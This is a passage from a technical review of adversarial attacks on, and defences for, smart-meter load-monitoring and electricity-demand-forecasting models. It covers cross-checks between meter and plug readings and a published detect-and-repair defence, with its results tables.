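On UCR-1, the defended detector did better under attack than the undefended one did without an attack. Adding and removing noise evidently improved the detector itself, so not all of the gain comes from resisting the attack. The attack's budget was 1.0, while this detector's certified radius averaged 0.02 to 0.23, depending on the dataset. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most of the protection shown in the table, and a better attack might reduce it.

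A server that receives one reading a minute can run 1,000 copies of each window through the classifier. Liu and colleagues used data-centre graphics processors, and a smart plug that reported every second could not process the copies fast enough.

### Checking one reading against another

A photograph usually comes with no second measurement of the same scene, but a home often has one. In a home without solar panels or a battery, the meter's total must at least cover what the smart plugs report, apart from measurement error. Suppose the kettle has a plug of its own, and an attacker edits the meter reading during the boil:

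| Watts | Unedited | Cut by 30 watts | Cut by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter total | 2,280 | 2,250 | 1,824 |
| Kettle plug | 2,040 | 2,040 | 2,040 |
| Left for the rest of the house | 240 | 210 | −216 |

A 20% cut, which is within Wang and Srikantha's limit, would leave −216 watts for the fridge and everything else. That is impossible, so comparing the data with the plug's reading reveals the edit. A 30-watt cut also helps to hide the kettle from the classifier, but it leaves a plausible 210 watts and passes the check.

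Comparing the meter with the plug fails as a check if the load really changes. When a householder switches a lamp on before and after the boil, the meter and the plug both measure correctly, so their readings agree. The check also fails if the attacker controls both channels and lowers the plug's reading by the same 456 watts. It misses edits that add power to the total, because an appliance without a metering plug could be drawing that power.

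Comparing plug readings with the meter causes false alarms when their clocks disagree. If the plug reports a kettle's power draw ten seconds before the meter does, the rest of the house briefly appears to draw −1,800 watts. Comparing one-minute averages would reduce the problem. Any home hub can easily do the arithmetic, so the main expense is the plugs. But householders control their own plugs, so the check protects them from outsiders and does little to protect a utility from a customer who is stealing electricity.

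Other rules make the attacker alter more numbers. A 2,040-watt kettle uses 102 watt-hours in three minutes. If the attacker lowers the plug's power readings to 1,584 watts, they add up to only 79 watt-hours, which won't match the plug's energy counter unless the attacker changes that too.

Checking a classifier's output against known appliance behaviour can expose a false result even when the input looks normal. The attack by He and colleagues made a microwave appear to run around the clock, which a simple limit on running time would catch. Their smaller edits, which blurred an appliance's timing without adding much power, would be harder to catch this way. A strict limit would also flag a fridge whose worn door seal keeps the compressor running.

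For two sensors that respond to the same event, *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* offers a more exact rule. It splits the change to sensor $c$ at time $t$ into a shared part and an independent part:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \epsilon^{\mathrm{com}}_c\,\delta^{\mathrm{com}}_t + \epsilon^{\mathrm{ind}}_c\,\delta^{\mathrm{ind}}_{t,c}$$

The attacker can shift both sensors' readings together within one budget, but a second budget limits how far the readings can move apart to what the sensors' separate electronic noise would cause. A home system could set the second budget from the normal variation in the load that the plugs don't measure. If that load usually stays between 100 and 400 watts, a sudden fall to 20 watts would be suspicious even though it is physically possible.

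Attackers who know a detection rule can limit their search to attacks that satisfy it. In *A Novel Adversarial FDI Attack and Defense Mechanism for Smart Grid Demand-Response*, Zhang and Sikdar study false versions of the demand forecasts that customers send to a utility before it sets prices. The attack raises forecast demand in some of the day's 48 half-hours but keeps the daily total unchanged, so a check on the total would miss it. Earlier work they cite found that falsifying 1% of demand could cut the attacker's bill by 10% on average.

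Zhang and Sikdar train detectors to catch such forecasts by adding random noise, combining internal features and widening the margin between the two labels' probabilities. They report higher accuracy without an attack and fewer successful attacks.

Checks across several sensors have the same weakness, as the ventilation attack by Haque and colleagues and the tests of event verification showed.

### Repairing the input to a forecast

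*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for electricity-demand forecasts that tries to repair a suspicious window of data, because rejecting it would leave the model with no input for its forecast. The defence leaves the forecasting model, a large pretrained network, unchanged.

Shi and colleagues use six small models that each examine one kind of evidence, such as the time of day, the shape of the forecast, or how well the forecaster predicts the later part of a window from the earlier part. One of the six checks whether the forecaster's output looks less suspicious after smoothing. A seventh model combines their confidence values and accepts or rejects the window. The researchers train all seven together by reinforcement learning, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and delay.

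When the system rejects a window, it searches the same customer's history for a similar clean one. It then splits the rejected signal into slow and fast components and uses the clean window to set how strongly to shrink the fast ones. If no past window is close enough, it uses a simple fallback forecast instead of repairing the signal.

The tests used two existing attacks on hourly data. DGA queries the forecaster repeatedly and needs no gradients, and GenIAS generates realistic-looking anomalies. The best version of the detector had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00, with the lowest on individual customers' data. A commercial anomaly detector never scored above 0.32, but beating it is weak evidence that the defence works well, because half the test windows were attacked and flagging every window would have scored 0.67.

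The repair results use relative squared error, where 0 is a perfect match with the clean version and 1 is as bad as a flat line at its average:

| Data and attack | Input, before → after repair | Forecast, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| US regions, DGA | 2.42 → 1.58 | 0.83 → 0.42 |
| Romania, DGA | 2.52 → 1.64 | 1.19 → 0.72 |
| Individual customers, DGA | 519,363 → 203,884 | 25.4 → 9.4 |
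| US regions, GenIAS | 11.5 → 1.92 | 10.4 → 1.14 |
| Romania, GenIAS | 9.52 → 1.77 | 5.42 → 0.63 |
| Individual customers, GenIAS | 144 → 88 | 196 → 118 |

Shi and colleagues emphasise that input error fell by up to 83%. Yet by this measure, every repaired input was still further from the clean input than a flat line would have been. Even the mildest attack changed the input by more than its normal variation, which probably made the attacks easier to detect.

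Forecasts recovered better than inputs for whole regions, but they remained far off for individual customers, whose data most resemble a household's. Nearly constant windows may inflate those figures, because the measure divides by the window's variation. The forecast column doesn't measure accuracy, because it compares each forecast with the one made from clean data, not with the electricity people later used.

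In a separate test of rejected windows, repair reduced the input error by 61.8% when the customer's history covered similar conditions, by 45.6% with another customer's history, and by 29.4% for rare events. For rare events, 9.7% of repairs made the forecast more than 1% worse. Data from a household's unusual days, such as a party or a return from holiday, would probably be the hardest to repair.

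Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its exact settings. The two attacks they ran come from earlier work, and they report none designed to evade the detector or survive the repair. An obvious attack to try would be a bias that builds up slowly over several days. The repair shrinks only components that repeat within about 32 hours, so if the detector missed this bias, the repair would leave it almost unchanged.

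Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and at most 14.5 milliseconds on a workstation with a high-end graphics card. In the design, both steps run at a local control centre because meters have too little computing power.

The same arrangement could be placed in front of a load-monitoring model, since it acts only on the input, but the repair step would need rethinking. A demand forecast can tolerate the loss of fast detail, whereas a disaggregation model relies on sharp jumps in power, such as when a kettle switches on. Smoothing out an attacker's perturbation could remove those jumps too.
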